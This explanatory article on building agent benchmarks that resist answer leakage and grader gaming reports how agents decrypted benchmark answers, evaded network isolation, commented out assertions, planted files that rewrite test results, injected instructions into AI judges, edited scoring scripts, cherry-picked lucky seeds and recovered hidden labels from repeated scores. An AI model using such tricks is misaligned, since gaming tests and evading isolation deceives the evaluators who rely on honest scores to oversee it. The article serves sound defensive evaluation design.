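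The effect on the score was small. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran the 11 questions. The team of agents still answered eight correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. A single agent had produced three unintended solutions, which Anthropic marked wrong without rerunning the questions, and that score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. Both scores fell by 0.24 percentage points, but marking all 11 of the team's solutions wrong would have lowered its score to about 85.9%.

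Unintended solutions were more common with several agents (0.87% of questions) than with one (0.24%). The Decoder presents these as rates of the decryption strategy, but they match the totals for all unintended solutions, which were 11 with several agents and three with one. The difference may arise because subagents searching in parallel have more chances to run into a leak, but 14 cases are too few to measure it precisely.

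The account also described a leak caused by the evaluation runs themselves. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares it to the scent trails that ants leave. Some shopping websites create a permanent page for each search, with the search terms in its address. When an agent searches for part of its question or a guess at the answer, the resulting page is public, so search engines can list it and an agent in a later run can find it. The page records what the earlier agent was looking for, which may be wrong, but each new run can add more pages, and nobody can block their addresses in advance.

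### Why encryption and canary strings do not help

BrowseComp used XOR encryption, which combines each bit of the text with a bit of the key. The result is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Applying the same key again restores the original:

```text
answer     0110
key        1010
encrypted  1100

encrypted  1100
key        1010
answer     0110
```

Encrypting the benchmark's questions and answers keeps readable copies out of training data and ordinary search results. But everyone who runs the benchmark has to decrypt them, so the designers published the key. An agent that can read code and run a program can decrypt them the same way an evaluator does.

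flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock* objects to the claim that the model cracked anything. That is fair, since the model broke no cipher. For a designer, though, it makes the case more worrying, because the trick needs no rare skill. In the 16 failed attempts, file formats and logins got in the way where the encryption would not have. Requiring people to request the answer file is a modest improvement for the same reason, and CAISI suggests it for solution write-ups. It stops working once somebody posts an open copy.

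A canary string is unique marker text that benchmark designers put in their files. Developers who collect training data can search for the string and discard any document that contains it. This works only if they filter, and only on copies that preserve the string.

The filtering happens before training, so it has no effect on an agent that opens a live web page during a run. An evaluator could make the agent's browser reject pages containing the string, but a write-up that paraphrases the answer and omits the string would still get through.

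*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts leaks by the defence they defeat and puts answers that an agent acquires during a run in a separate category. Keeping a test set private protects against these leaks only until a copy becomes reachable online. The defences the paper lists for this category are cleaning the environment, isolating it, and reviewing transcripts.

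### What each defence costs

Holding the answers on another machine is usually the cheapest defence. The harness collects the agent's work when the run ends and passes it to a grader elsewhere, so the agent's computer never contains the reference solution or hidden tests. The added cost is mostly a second environment for grading. The agent may still find copies of the answers on the web, and if it is allowed to submit many guesses, it can sometimes infer the hidden answers from its scores. This defence also doesn't suit some tasks, such as hacking challenges, where the flag often has to be on the target server because the agent is being tested on whether it can break in and read it.

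Running the agent offline also keeps it from finding answers on the web. The agent still has to reach the server that runs its model, so Dan and colleagues allow connections only to that address while the agent works. They also turn off search tools that run outside the agent's isolated computer, because a firewall around that computer would not block them. In one run, a Gemini model disguised a download request as traffic to the model's server, and the address restriction blocked it.

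Working offline seems to hinder agents little on coding tasks. Each of the 642 tasks that remained in the revised benchmark was solved by at least one frontier system, and the best system solved 99.4%, so the restriction made none of them impossible. Some of that success could come from memory, because the public fixes are older than the models. When a package was missing, some agents built a fake version of it, which creates a new problem for the grader.

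CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline. In its transcripts, agents mostly used the internet to install packages, which a designer can do for them. For cybersecurity evaluations, CAISI instead limited agents to a list of permitted sites and left package installation available. Agents in those evaluations had also consulted software documentation and used FactorDB, a public database of factored numbers that can help with cryptography challenges. A human contestant would use these too, so a fully offline run could understate the model's ability.

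A permitted site can still contain an answer. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, o3 obtained the repaired libraries from package registries. An evaluator who allows registries for a bug-fixing task needs to restrict package versions as well as sites. The risk is smaller for a capture-the-flag challenge, because the solution is rarely a package. CAISI plans to keep monitoring what agents try to reach so that it can adjust its list of permitted sites.

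A list of forbidden sites leaves more of the web available to the agent. It's easy to start but never complete, so somebody has to extend it whenever a new leak appears, and blocking a whole site also removes its legitimate pages. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic used a list of 27 address patterns, ranging from all of Hugging Face to a single post on X and one discussion on Hacker News. The company also had a model review every transcript for leaked answers, and an improved version of that check later found three more cases.

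For evaluations of web search, a designer can instead give the agent a fixed collection of saved pages. Chen et al. (2026) point out that the live web changes as people add and remove pages, which can change a benchmark's difficulty. A fixed collection avoids this, and the designer can scan it for answers before the first run. But someone has to assemble it, and searching it is less realistic than searching the open web.

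Isolation can also fail outright. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation built on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Angulo and colleagues know of no control that reliably prevents a capable agent from breaking out, and they recommend monitoring the boundary so that evaluators at least notice when one does.

Private or newly written tasks allow the most realistic conditions, since an agent can have full use of the web if the answers aren't there. This is why Jain prefers evaluations built from private repositories. Such tasks also take the most work. In the SWE-Bench Pro revision, 23 engineers spent 404 hours just reviewing the 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task, and writing a new task presumably takes longer.

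New tasks also become less secure as they age. Wang and colleagues found nearly a quarter of the answers exposed in MedMCQA, an exam set from 2022. The share was only about 1% in MedXpertQA, which dates from 2025. The two sets differ in more than age, but older answers have had more time to spread.

Keeping tasks private slows this down but makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Publishing the transcripts would let others look for mistakes and gaming, but it would also reveal the tasks. CAISI suggests releasing data on a representative subset and holding back the rest.

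## Building a grader that accepts only the intended work

On the bill-splitting task, the designer wants a repaired function, but the grader only checks whether two tests pass. A grader can accept work that doesn't do the job, which makes grader gaming possible, or reject work that does. Designers have to watch for both errors, because making a grader stricter often reduces the first but increases the second.

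### Tests that accept wrong code

The two tests for `split_bill` can't catch the hard-coded answer for 100 cents. A better grader could generate thousands of random bills and check each result for properties that every correct answer has:

```python
def acceptable(total, people, shares):
    return (len(shares) == people
            and sum(shares) == total
            and max(shares) - min(shares) <= 1)
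```

The hard-coded version now fails as soon as seven people split 100 cents. An honest fix passes however its author wrote it.

But the last condition isn't in the bug report. Suppose an agent gives all the leftover cents to the first person. Its function returns 34, 33 and 33 for the reported case, and the shares always add up, so it meets every requirement in the report. With seven people, though, the first pays 16 cents and the others pay 14, so the grader rejects the function. The designer has to either add the condition to the task text or remove it from the grader.

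Random inputs also help only if they vary in the ways that matter. KernelBench uses arrays of random numbers to test programs written for graphics chips. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that the benchmark changed the numbers but never the arrays' shape or layout in memory, and estimates that this inflated the share of programs judged correct by 31 percentage points.

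CAISI searched its SWE-bench Verified transcripts for code fitted to the tests. It found that o4-mini had passed five of 498 tasks this way, and found no cases for GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4 or R1-0528. In one task, an assertion (a line that stops the program if some condition is false) failed when a set of keys and values overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates, but o4-mini commented out the assertion so that it no longer ran, and submitted that as the fix.

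CAISI suggests adding hidden tests that use different values from the tests an agent can see, which would catch most hard-coded answers. Hidden tests don't catch everything, since o4-mini passed those five tasks even though SWE-bench Verified hides its scoring tests.

Five in 498 is a low rate, but CAISI counted only patches that would clearly fail as real fixes. Many more patches pass but are wrong in less obvious ways. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench and found 26 tasks in the Verified set whose original tests were too weak. Of the 584 patches that had passed those tests, 92 were wrong.

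Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests more systematically. They first generated tests for relevant lines of code that the original tests never ran. Then they had a language model write plausible but wrong patches, and added tests that these patches failed. The stronger suites rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests, or about one in five. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

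One example comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The human fix converts the password to text first. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed without the conversion. A stronger test with a non-text password rejected them. A password stored as a number is unusual, and some engineers would say the stronger test enforces an unstated requirement instead of catching a bug.

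That ambiguity affects most attempts to count wrong patches. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used an AI auditor to search for inputs on which Claude Opus 4.8's passing patches behaved differently from the human fix. Opus 4.8 passed 85.0% of SWE-bench Verified, but the auditor found no such input for patches covering only 58.2% of the benchmark. The difference of 26.8 points is 31.5% of the passing patches, though the paper describes it as about a quarter.

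But a patch that differs from the human fix isn't necessarily wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier audit of 77 patches with suspicious differences. The reviewers judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Wu and colleagues also note that 53 of the 500 tasks in SWE-ABS at first received new tests that depended on particular details of the human fix. Yu and colleagues revised or removed those tests before reporting their results, but some of the remaining rejections may still be mistakes.

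A formal proof can cover every input instead of a sample. For each SWE-bench Verified task, Ma and colleagues built a mathematical specification of the correct behaviour, so that a computer could check whether a program always meets it. Opus 4.8 passed the ordinary hidden tests on about 95% of tasks when given the specification.

But someone still has to write a specification of what the user wanted. When Opus 4.8 had to write its own, its pass rate did not improve, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. Most of the failures described part of the required behaviour and left the rest unspecified. The prover also checks a version of the code written in the prover's language, so AI judges have to confirm that this version matches the Python patch.

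### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of training contamination and because its tests rejected correct work.

OpenAI had audited 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in the tests or task description of 59.4% of the audited tasks:

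- In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, so they failed many solutions that worked.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description never mentioned.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

In one task, the agent had to fix a tool that draws diagrams of Python code but ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description. If an agent fixes the tool but gives its function a different name, the tests crash before checking anything. In another task, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three, but the agent received a description of only one.

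Secondary accounts sometimes get the direction of these errors wrong. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* presents the audit as evidence that incorrect solutions could pass, but according to OpenAI's own page, the flawed tests reject correct submissions.

The way OpenAI chose its sample helps explain why it found this kind of error. Because o3 would usually pass a task whose tests accept almost anything, such a task would rarely have entered the audit. The result is therefore compatible with the many wrong patches that Yu and colleagues found. The sampling also means that 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, as Wu and colleagues caution. That share is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, and OpenAI did not audit the tasks outside its sample.

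In its later audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI found that some tests were too strict and others checked too little. Human reviewers found that tests checking too little were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in OpenAI's AI-assisted review.

Overly strict tests can also reward a model for remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For example, the tests for one Django task required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. In its visible reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A model without that memory could have written equally good code and failed.

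### Why SWE-bench trusts the agent's files

Even perfect tests are useless if the agent can change their reported results. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* explains how this can happen on SWE-bench:

1. The agent finishes, and the harness collects its changes, including any new files.
2. The harness applies those changes to a copy of the project in an isolated container.
3. It restores the test files that the original programmers changed, in case the agent edited them. It leaves other files alone.
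4. It starts the test program, which automatically loads certain configuration files from the project folder. If the agent created one, the test program loads that too.
5. Code in such a file can alter the result of each test before the test program prints it.
6. The harness reads the printed results and awards the score.

The agent's code is supposed to be only the thing being tested, but it can also affect the program that reports the verdict. The harness treats a printed "passed" as proof that a test ran and passed, but the agent's files can print the same text. In the paper's demonstration, a single short file passed nearly every task without fixing anything.

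This problem is older than language models. Wu and colleagues describe an early program-repair experiment that included bugs in PHP, a programming language. The tests ran on the same copy of PHP that the repair system was changing, so the modified program was part of its own grader.

CAISI saw agents try to interfere with the tests, though the attempts it gives as examples all failed. Five models edited test files, o4-mini most often, but the harness restored the originals before scoring. o3 also tried to make the tests use a newer version of the library that was already fixed, for instance by adding a file that changes how Python starts.

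### Separating the agent from the verdict

Restoring the test files protects only the files on the designer's list. It is safer to start with a clean copy of the project and transfer only the kinds of changes the task requires. For `split_bill`, the harness could copy the one source file and discard the agent's other changes. On a large project this may discard a new file that the fix needs, so the designer has to state in the task text which changes will be kept and check that known solutions fit within those limits.

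Grading on a separate machine keeps an agent from changing the grader during its run. Password protection on the agent's own machine may not be enough. SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, stored its tests there in a password-protected archive, but Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could replace the tests without knowing the password and score 100% without completing any task.

But a separate machine doesn't solve the SWE-bench problem if the harness copies the agent's files there and lets them run inside the test program. The designer needs to separate the agent's code from the code that decides the score. For `split_bill`, one process could run the agent's function while another, which the agent's code can't reach, sends the function bills and checks the numbers it returns. This works well for a function with simple inputs and outputs, but many real test suites inspect a program's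 internal objects and would need rewriting first.

The grader should also read those results strictly. It should require a fixed format, never run an agent's answer as code, and confirm that every required test ran. Unintentional errors in reading results matter too. Wu and colleagues report that fixing the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs changed the verdict on 79 patches in the Verified set.

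A grader should record a crash during scoring as an error, separate from a pass or a failure, and someone should then look at the run. MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions, catches any error during scoring and records an empty score, which later code doesn't treat as a failure. But counting every crash as a failure may punish good work. An agent that can cause crashes on purpose still shouldn't get to retry without penalty each time.

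In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured the overhead of locking the grader. They gave agents three machine-learning projects: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Each project folder contained the scoring script, which the agents could edit. The researchers told the agents to improve the score but did not mention tampering.

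The researchers compared four setups. They could leave everything open, calculate the score with a clean copy of the script kept outside the folder, block the training code from reading the test data, or do both. Scripted attacks then tried to edit the scoring script and to read the test data:

| Setup | Attack on the scoring script | Attack on the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Everything open | 100% succeeded | 100% succeeded |
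| Score calculated outside | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary agents edited the scoring process in about half of their runs, and none tried to read the test data. When Atinafu and Cohen calculated the score outside the folder, these edits could no longer affect it. The median run took 25–31% longer with this protection. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, both protections together added only about 2%, so most of the extra time depended on what the agents did.

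The 50% figure is weak evidence about current agents. Both models were small and old, and the study counted any change to the scoring script as an attempt, even a harmless one. The runs were split evenly between two agent designs, so one design may have edited the script nearly every time and the other almost never. The lock is useful whatever the rate, because editing the local copy has no effect if the official score comes from a copy the agent can't reach.

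The block on test data is less complete. Atinafu and Cohen acknowledge that their monitoring can miss files read by a separate program that the training code starts. They also did not test whether an agent could break out of the environment.

### Checking the state of a system

Some tasks, such as booking a flight or breaking into a server, don't produce code that a grader can test. The grader can instead check the system afterwards for the expected change, but several things could cause that change.

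CAISI found that agents could pass tasks on its internal version of CVE-Bench without using the intended flaw. In one task, the agent was supposed to send a specially formatted request that used a known flaw to put a server into an infinite loop. GPT-4o instead kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server had gone down, so it recorded a success. Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini and o1 also bypassed the intended flaw in some tasks, and several models often found the same loophole.

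In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe similar faults that they repaired in their benchmark. They became suspicious when an agent built on GPT-4o kept succeeding at a fairly complex attack, which required making a web application send a request to a forbidden server. The old grader checked only whether that server had received a request, and the agents had contacted it themselves. The new grader counts only requests from the web application.

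The second major repair was to the grading of attacks that use delays to steal information from a database. The attacker sends a command that means "pause for five seconds if the first letter of the password is A" and learns the answer from how long the database takes to respond. The old grader searched the database's log for a pause command, so agents could pass by putting one in a part of the request that never ran. Now they have to extract data from a particular column, which is much harder to do by accident or by a shortcut.

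The developers also fixed two tasks that had counted a failed login as a successful attack. *CyberEvolver* (2026) reports that a later release stopped accepting an uploaded file as proof of success and required the agent to run code on the server.

The two major repairs lowered agents' success rates by up to 10% and up to 32.5%. It isn't clear what the 32.5% is a percentage of, because the change to the database check affected nine of the benchmark's 40 tasks and could have lowered the overall success rate by at most 22.5 percentage points.

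Requiring a secret from the target works because the agent has few ways to get it without doing the intended work. There is no equally specific proof that an agent crashed a server in the intended way. For such tasks, CAISI suggests adding an AI judge that reads the transcript and fails any run that broke the rules.

State checks can also reward an agent for doing nothing. τ-bench tests customer-service agents, and 38% of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The correct final state for these tasks is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that always returned an empty response scored 38%, slightly more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Running the grader without an agent, as *Anchor* did, would reveal this immediately.

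A grader can also reject a correct result when the system around it changes. The original OSWorld benchmark located information on live websites by its position in the page's code. After some sites changed their design, 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section stopped working. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one leading agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points.

A successful attack can break the grader. *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap* (Bulanek, 2026) describes several CVE-Bench runs in which the grader crashed and the harness recorded a failed attack. Bulanek reproduced some of the crashes without an AI model, by leaving the server in a state that a real attack could cause. The security company Bulanek founded was testing its own agent, so it had an interest in finding missed successes, and the report doesn't estimate how much fixing the fault would change scores. The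 fault would hurt strong agents most, because an attack that fails completely leaves the server in a state the grader can handle.

### Matching text

When a task has a short answer, the simplest grader compares the agent's text with the correct text. If the two must match exactly, an agent that answers "1 hour 3 minutes" fails a question whose stored answer is "63 minutes". The designer can prevent this by asking for a number of minutes and telling the agent to write nothing else.

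Many graders instead check whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the agent's response. This tolerates different wording, but an agent can pass by listing every likely answer. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could pass a few τ-bench tasks by printing the entire database. A simple search may also accept "the flight is not delayed" when the correct answer is "delayed".

Requiring one answer in a fixed format closes most of these gaps, as long as the answer is hard to guess. Cybench, for example, uses secret flags. CAISI found that all 14 models it checked had tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and no guess succeeded. Guessing on yes-or-no questions would earn half the marks on average.

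### AI judges

An AI judge can recognise that "63 minutes" and "just over an hour" may mean the same thing, and it can mark essays or explanations that no fixed rule could. It can also make errors that are hard to predict. WebArena uses both text matching and an AI judge. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that when the correct length of a route was 63 minutes, WebArena accepted "45 + 8 minutes", which adds up to 53. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's judge accepted an empty reply to questions with no valid answer.

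Before using a judge, a designer should compare its verdicts with human verdicts and check that it gives the same verdict when it grades the same answer twice. The comparison should include correct answers in unexpected forms, since a judge that follows the reference answer too closely will reject them.

A judge is also vulnerable to prompt injection, which doesn't affect ordinary text matching. WebArena inserts the agent's final answer directly into the judge's prompt, with nothing to separate it from the marking instructions, so the judge may follow an instruction in the answer to mark it correct. An agent on SWE-bench can interfere with its own grading in a similar way, by adding code to the test program.

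*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* recommends that the harness clearly mark where the agent's text begins and ends, remove anything that looks like an instruction, and require the verdict in a fixed format. It also recommends having the judge examine particular claims instead of the whole transcript, and using simple rules to check the judge's decision where possible.

None of these defences is complete. Markers around the agent's words don't guarantee that the judge will ignore instructions inside them. Removing suspicious sentences can damage an honest answer, for instance if the task was to write instructions for another AI system. A fixed format prevents a confusing verdict, but the verdict can still be wrong.

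It makes sense to let a judge decide only what simpler checks can't. On τ-bench's impossible airline tasks, a state check can confirm that the agent left the ticket unchanged, and another check can reject empty replies. The judge then only has to decide whether the agent told the customer why the change wasn't allowed.

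## Limiting what an agent can learn from its scores

Scores can reveal the hidden answers even if the designer keeps the answer key on another machine and locks the grader. Each score depends on those answers, so an agent that repeatedly revises and resubmits its work learns a little about them from each score. This hardly matters if the agent submits once, but it is a serious problem when the task is to improve something over many attempts, as in machine-learning research, because the agent needs some feedback to do the work.

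### Nine agents on a research problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this kind of task to a team of AI agents. Anthropic published a shorter account of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, in April 2026.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the research problem of weak-to-strong supervision as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model takes the person's place and labels a set of examples, making some mistakes. A larger model then trains on those labels, and the aim is for it to outperform the small model by as much as possible.

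Burns and colleagues measure success as *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which combines three scores on the same test: the weak teacher's score, the larger student model's score after training on the teacher's labels, and the larger model's score after training on the correct labels instead, which serves as the ceiling.

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of the test right, the ceiling is 80% and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so the PGR is 0.75. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

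Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked on raising this number. Each started with its own sandbox (an isolated computer) and a different, loosely worded research direction. They shared findings on a forum and exchanged code. The teacher and student were small open models, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and Qwen3-4B-Base, so one training run took less than two hours. The three yes-or-no tasks were judging which of two chatbot replies is better, whether a maths answer is correct, and whether a program is correct.

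Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels for both the training and test examples from the sandboxes. The agents still had the test questions, because they had to send a prediction for each one to a remote server, which sent back a PGR. They could submit predictions as often as they liked.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the chat task, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 in computing and model costs, or $22 per agent-hour.

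The agents' score of 0.97 came from the test set they had been submitting to all along. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions turned it into a validation set, which is data for choosing between methods rather than for measuring the winner. The agents also made far more attempts than two people could. Still, luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the gap between teacher and ceiling were 20 points, as in the example above, going from 0.23 to 0.97 would take almost 15 points of accuracy. Luck could more easily explain the winner's lead over the agents' runner-up method, which scored 0.93, because with the same gap that lead would be less than one point.

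### What the agents exploited

The researchers had worked to make the tasks hard to game. They made sure a model couldn't solve them from memorised training data. They balanced correct and incorrect programs at every difficulty level, so that difficulty wouldn't predict the label. They also collected programs from several language models, so that one model's writing style wouldn't reveal the label.

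The agents found other patterns. On the maths task, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so one agent ignored the teacher and had the student always choose it. The coding task used programs written by a variety of models as a protection, but one agent grouped them by model and worked out which groups contained more correct programs.

Agents also wrote tests for the programs, ran them and got the labels from the results. A sensible programmer would do the same, but the task was supposed to measure learning from a weak teacher, and an agent that can run the code needs neither the teacher nor the student. This is a gap in the task design, since the environment let agents get the labels without using the ability being tested.

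The remaining two tricks relied on the scorer. Some agents trained the same model with many random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training), used the best-scoring model to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Others worked out test labels by changing individual predictions and seeing how the PGR changed.

The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new tricks. The researchers used the chat task for the main experiment because it was the hardest to game, and kept maths and code for testing whether methods transferred. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries, which protects the results only if they caught the important ones. An agent that runs programs leaves obvious commands in its transcript, but seed selection is harder to distinguish from ordinary research,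 in which people also keep the best-scoring model.

### Recovering labels from a score

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items and an agent's first submission scores 70.0%. The agent changes its prediction on one item from "no" to "yes", leaves the other 999 alone and submits again:

| New score | What the agent learns |
|---|---|
| 70.1% | The label is "yes" |
| 69.9% | The label is "no" |

Each further submission reveals another label, so about 1,000 submissions recover the whole answer key. This is solution contamination even though the agent never opens a file it shouldn't. Reporting PGR instead of accuracy doesn't help, because the teacher's score and the ceiling stay fixed, so a single item still changes the PGR. If the teacher's score is 20 points below the ceiling, one item moves the PGR by 0.005.

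The agents in the experiment recovered labels only for the five items where they estimated their predictions were most uncertain. Correcting five coin-flip guesses on a 1,000-item test would add about a quarter of a percentage point on average, and half a point at most. The gain is small, but it takes only a handful of submissions, so a moderate limit on submissions wouldn't prevent it.

An agent can do much better without looking at any particular item. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on machine-learning competitions that starts with completely random answer sheets:

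1. Submit, say, 400 random sheets for the 1,000 items.
2. Keep the sheets that score above 50%. There will be about 200 of them, and on average they will be right on about 51.3% of items.
3. On each item, give the answer that most of the kept sheets gave.

Each kept sheet is only slightly better than chance, but the advantages of 200 sheets add up. By a standard approximation, the combined sheet scores about 64% on this test. It would score 50% on any other items, because it contains no knowledge of the subject.

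Ordinary analysis can have the same effect without an attack. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues generated data with random attributes and labels, so no classifier could truly beat 50% accuracy. Following a common procedure, they found attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, checked them against held-out data, and built a classifier from the ones that passed. With 10,000 held-out records and 500 selected attributes, the classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the same held-out data. They had already used that data to choose the attributes, so it could no longer measure accuracy fairly.

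### Selecting lucky seeds

Two runs of the same method with different seeds rarely get the same score. Suppose a method averages 70%, with a standard deviation of one point between seeds. If an agent reports only its best run, the method looks better than it is, and the expected advantage depends on how many seeds it tried:

| Seeds tried | Best run's lead over the average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 points |
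| 100 | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points |

So the best of 100 seeds would score about 72.5%, although the method hasn't changed. Those 2.5 points of luck raise the PGR more when the gap is small. They add 0.125 with a 20-point gap and 0.25 with a 10-point gap, and the latter is more than the human researchers' score.

One of the 100 trained models may really be slightly better than the others, and the designer has to test it on fresh items to find out. But to support a claim about the method, the designer has to average the method's scores over several new seeds, preferably ones the designer chooses.

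*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a follow-up experiment in which agents developed training methods against problems such as deception and flattery. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of the 39, the agent had rerun the same model in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. Chen and colleagues note that even without cheating, their agents' best result is biased upwards because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

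### Caps and coarser scores

The obvious defence is to limit the number of submissions. Wen and colleagues found that this suppressed gaming only when agents were limited to about ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks. The table of seeds partly explains this, since cutting the number of tries from 1,000 to 100 reduces the gain from luck by only 0.7 points. A limit also has to cover all the agents that share results, because nine agents with ten submissions each and a common forum have 90 submissions between them.

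Another option is to round the scores. If the server reports whole percentages, 70.0% and 70.1% look the same, so changing one answer usually leaves the reported score unchanged. But an agent can adjust its predictions until its score is just below a rounding threshold. With 694 of 1,000 answers correct, it sees 69%, and correcting any one more answer raises that to 70%. Rounding has to be very coarse to stop the attack that uses random answer sheets. Blum and Hardt prove that this attack works as long as the rounding error stays within 1/√n, where n is the number of items. For 1,000 items that is 3.2 percentage points, and hiding differences of that size would also hide many real improvements.

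An agent may not need to see numerical scores. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, ran Claude-based research agents on eight machine-learning tasks and told them only whether each new model had beaten the best so far. The resulting models were as good as or slightly better than those of agents that saw full numerical scores, when tested on data that the agents never got feedback from.

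Such sparse feedback also makes it possible to calculate a limit on overfitting. Suppose an agent has 50 submissions and the run stops after seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall anywhere among the remaining 49, which allows about 14 million possible histories. The agent's final model can depend on the hidden labels only through the history it saw. However cleverly it searched, it was choosing among at most 14 million models, and a large enough test can measure all of them fairly well at once:

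error ≤ √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

Here N is the number of histories, n is the number of test items, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. With 5,000 items and a 5% failure probability divided equally among the seven improvements, the bound is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the last. On the five tasks where Bertran and colleagues could apply a bound of this kind, the actual differences ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points.

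The agents tested by Bertran and colleagues didn't overfit noticeably with full scores either, which is surprising given Anthropic's result. The prompt may be part of the reason, since it only told the agents to try a range of approaches and let the metric decide. Also, unlike in Anthropic's experiment, the agents submitted models to an evaluation program and never had the validation examples in their workspace, so they couldn't change the prediction on one chosen item. When the researchers gave agents the examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 recorded models scored more than 10% better on validation than on the hidden data.

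If the task allows it, the designer should have the agent submit a trained model or a program, then run it on items the agent has never seen. Chen and colleagues did this in the follow-up. This prevents an agent from recovering labels item by item, but it doesn't prevent seed selection or protect the training data. An agent could still run all the programs in the training set to find their correct labels, train the student on those, and submit an excellent model that had learned nothing from the weak teacher.

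### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Caps limit how often an agent gets feedback. Two methods from 2015 instead limit how much each answer reveals.

The *reusable holdout* of Dwork and colleagues works like a checker that speaks up only when something is wrong. The analyst can use the training data freely but can reach the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each submission, it does the following:

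1. It calculates the accuracy on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two are close, it returns the training accuracy, which the analyst already knew.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out accuracy with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Random noise also blurs the threshold, so an analyst can't exploit its exact position as they could with rounding. Suppose the threshold is four points. If a model scores 82% on the training data and 81% on the held-out data, the analyst is told 82%. If it scores 90% and 80%, the analyst is told something like 80.6% and learns that the model has overfitted. In the experiment with random labels, this method prevented the false score of 63%.

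Only overfitting uses up the budget under this scheme, so honest work uses almost none of it. Hardt (2015) writes in *The reusable holdout* that the number of times an analyst can use the held-out data grows roughly with the square of the size of that data. In their experiment, Dwork and colleagues used less noise and a lower threshold than their proof requires, so the practical version has weaker guarantees than the theoretical one.

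It also doesn't fit the Anthropic experiment directly, because the agents there had no correct training labels and returning the training accuracy would have leaked information about them. However, the proof works with any estimate in place of the training accuracy, so an agent could send its own forecast, such as "this should score 78%", and hear back only if the forecast was badly off.

The *Ladder*, from Blum and Hardt, is simpler and needs only the test set. The scorer remembers the best score so far. If a new submission beats it by a set margin, the scorer announces the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old one. With a margin of one point:

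| Submission | Actual score | Score the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 70.0% | 70% |
| One prediction changed | 70.1% | 70% |
| A different prediction changed | 69.9% | 70% |
| Better method | 72.3% | 72% |
| Worse method | 68.0% | 72% |

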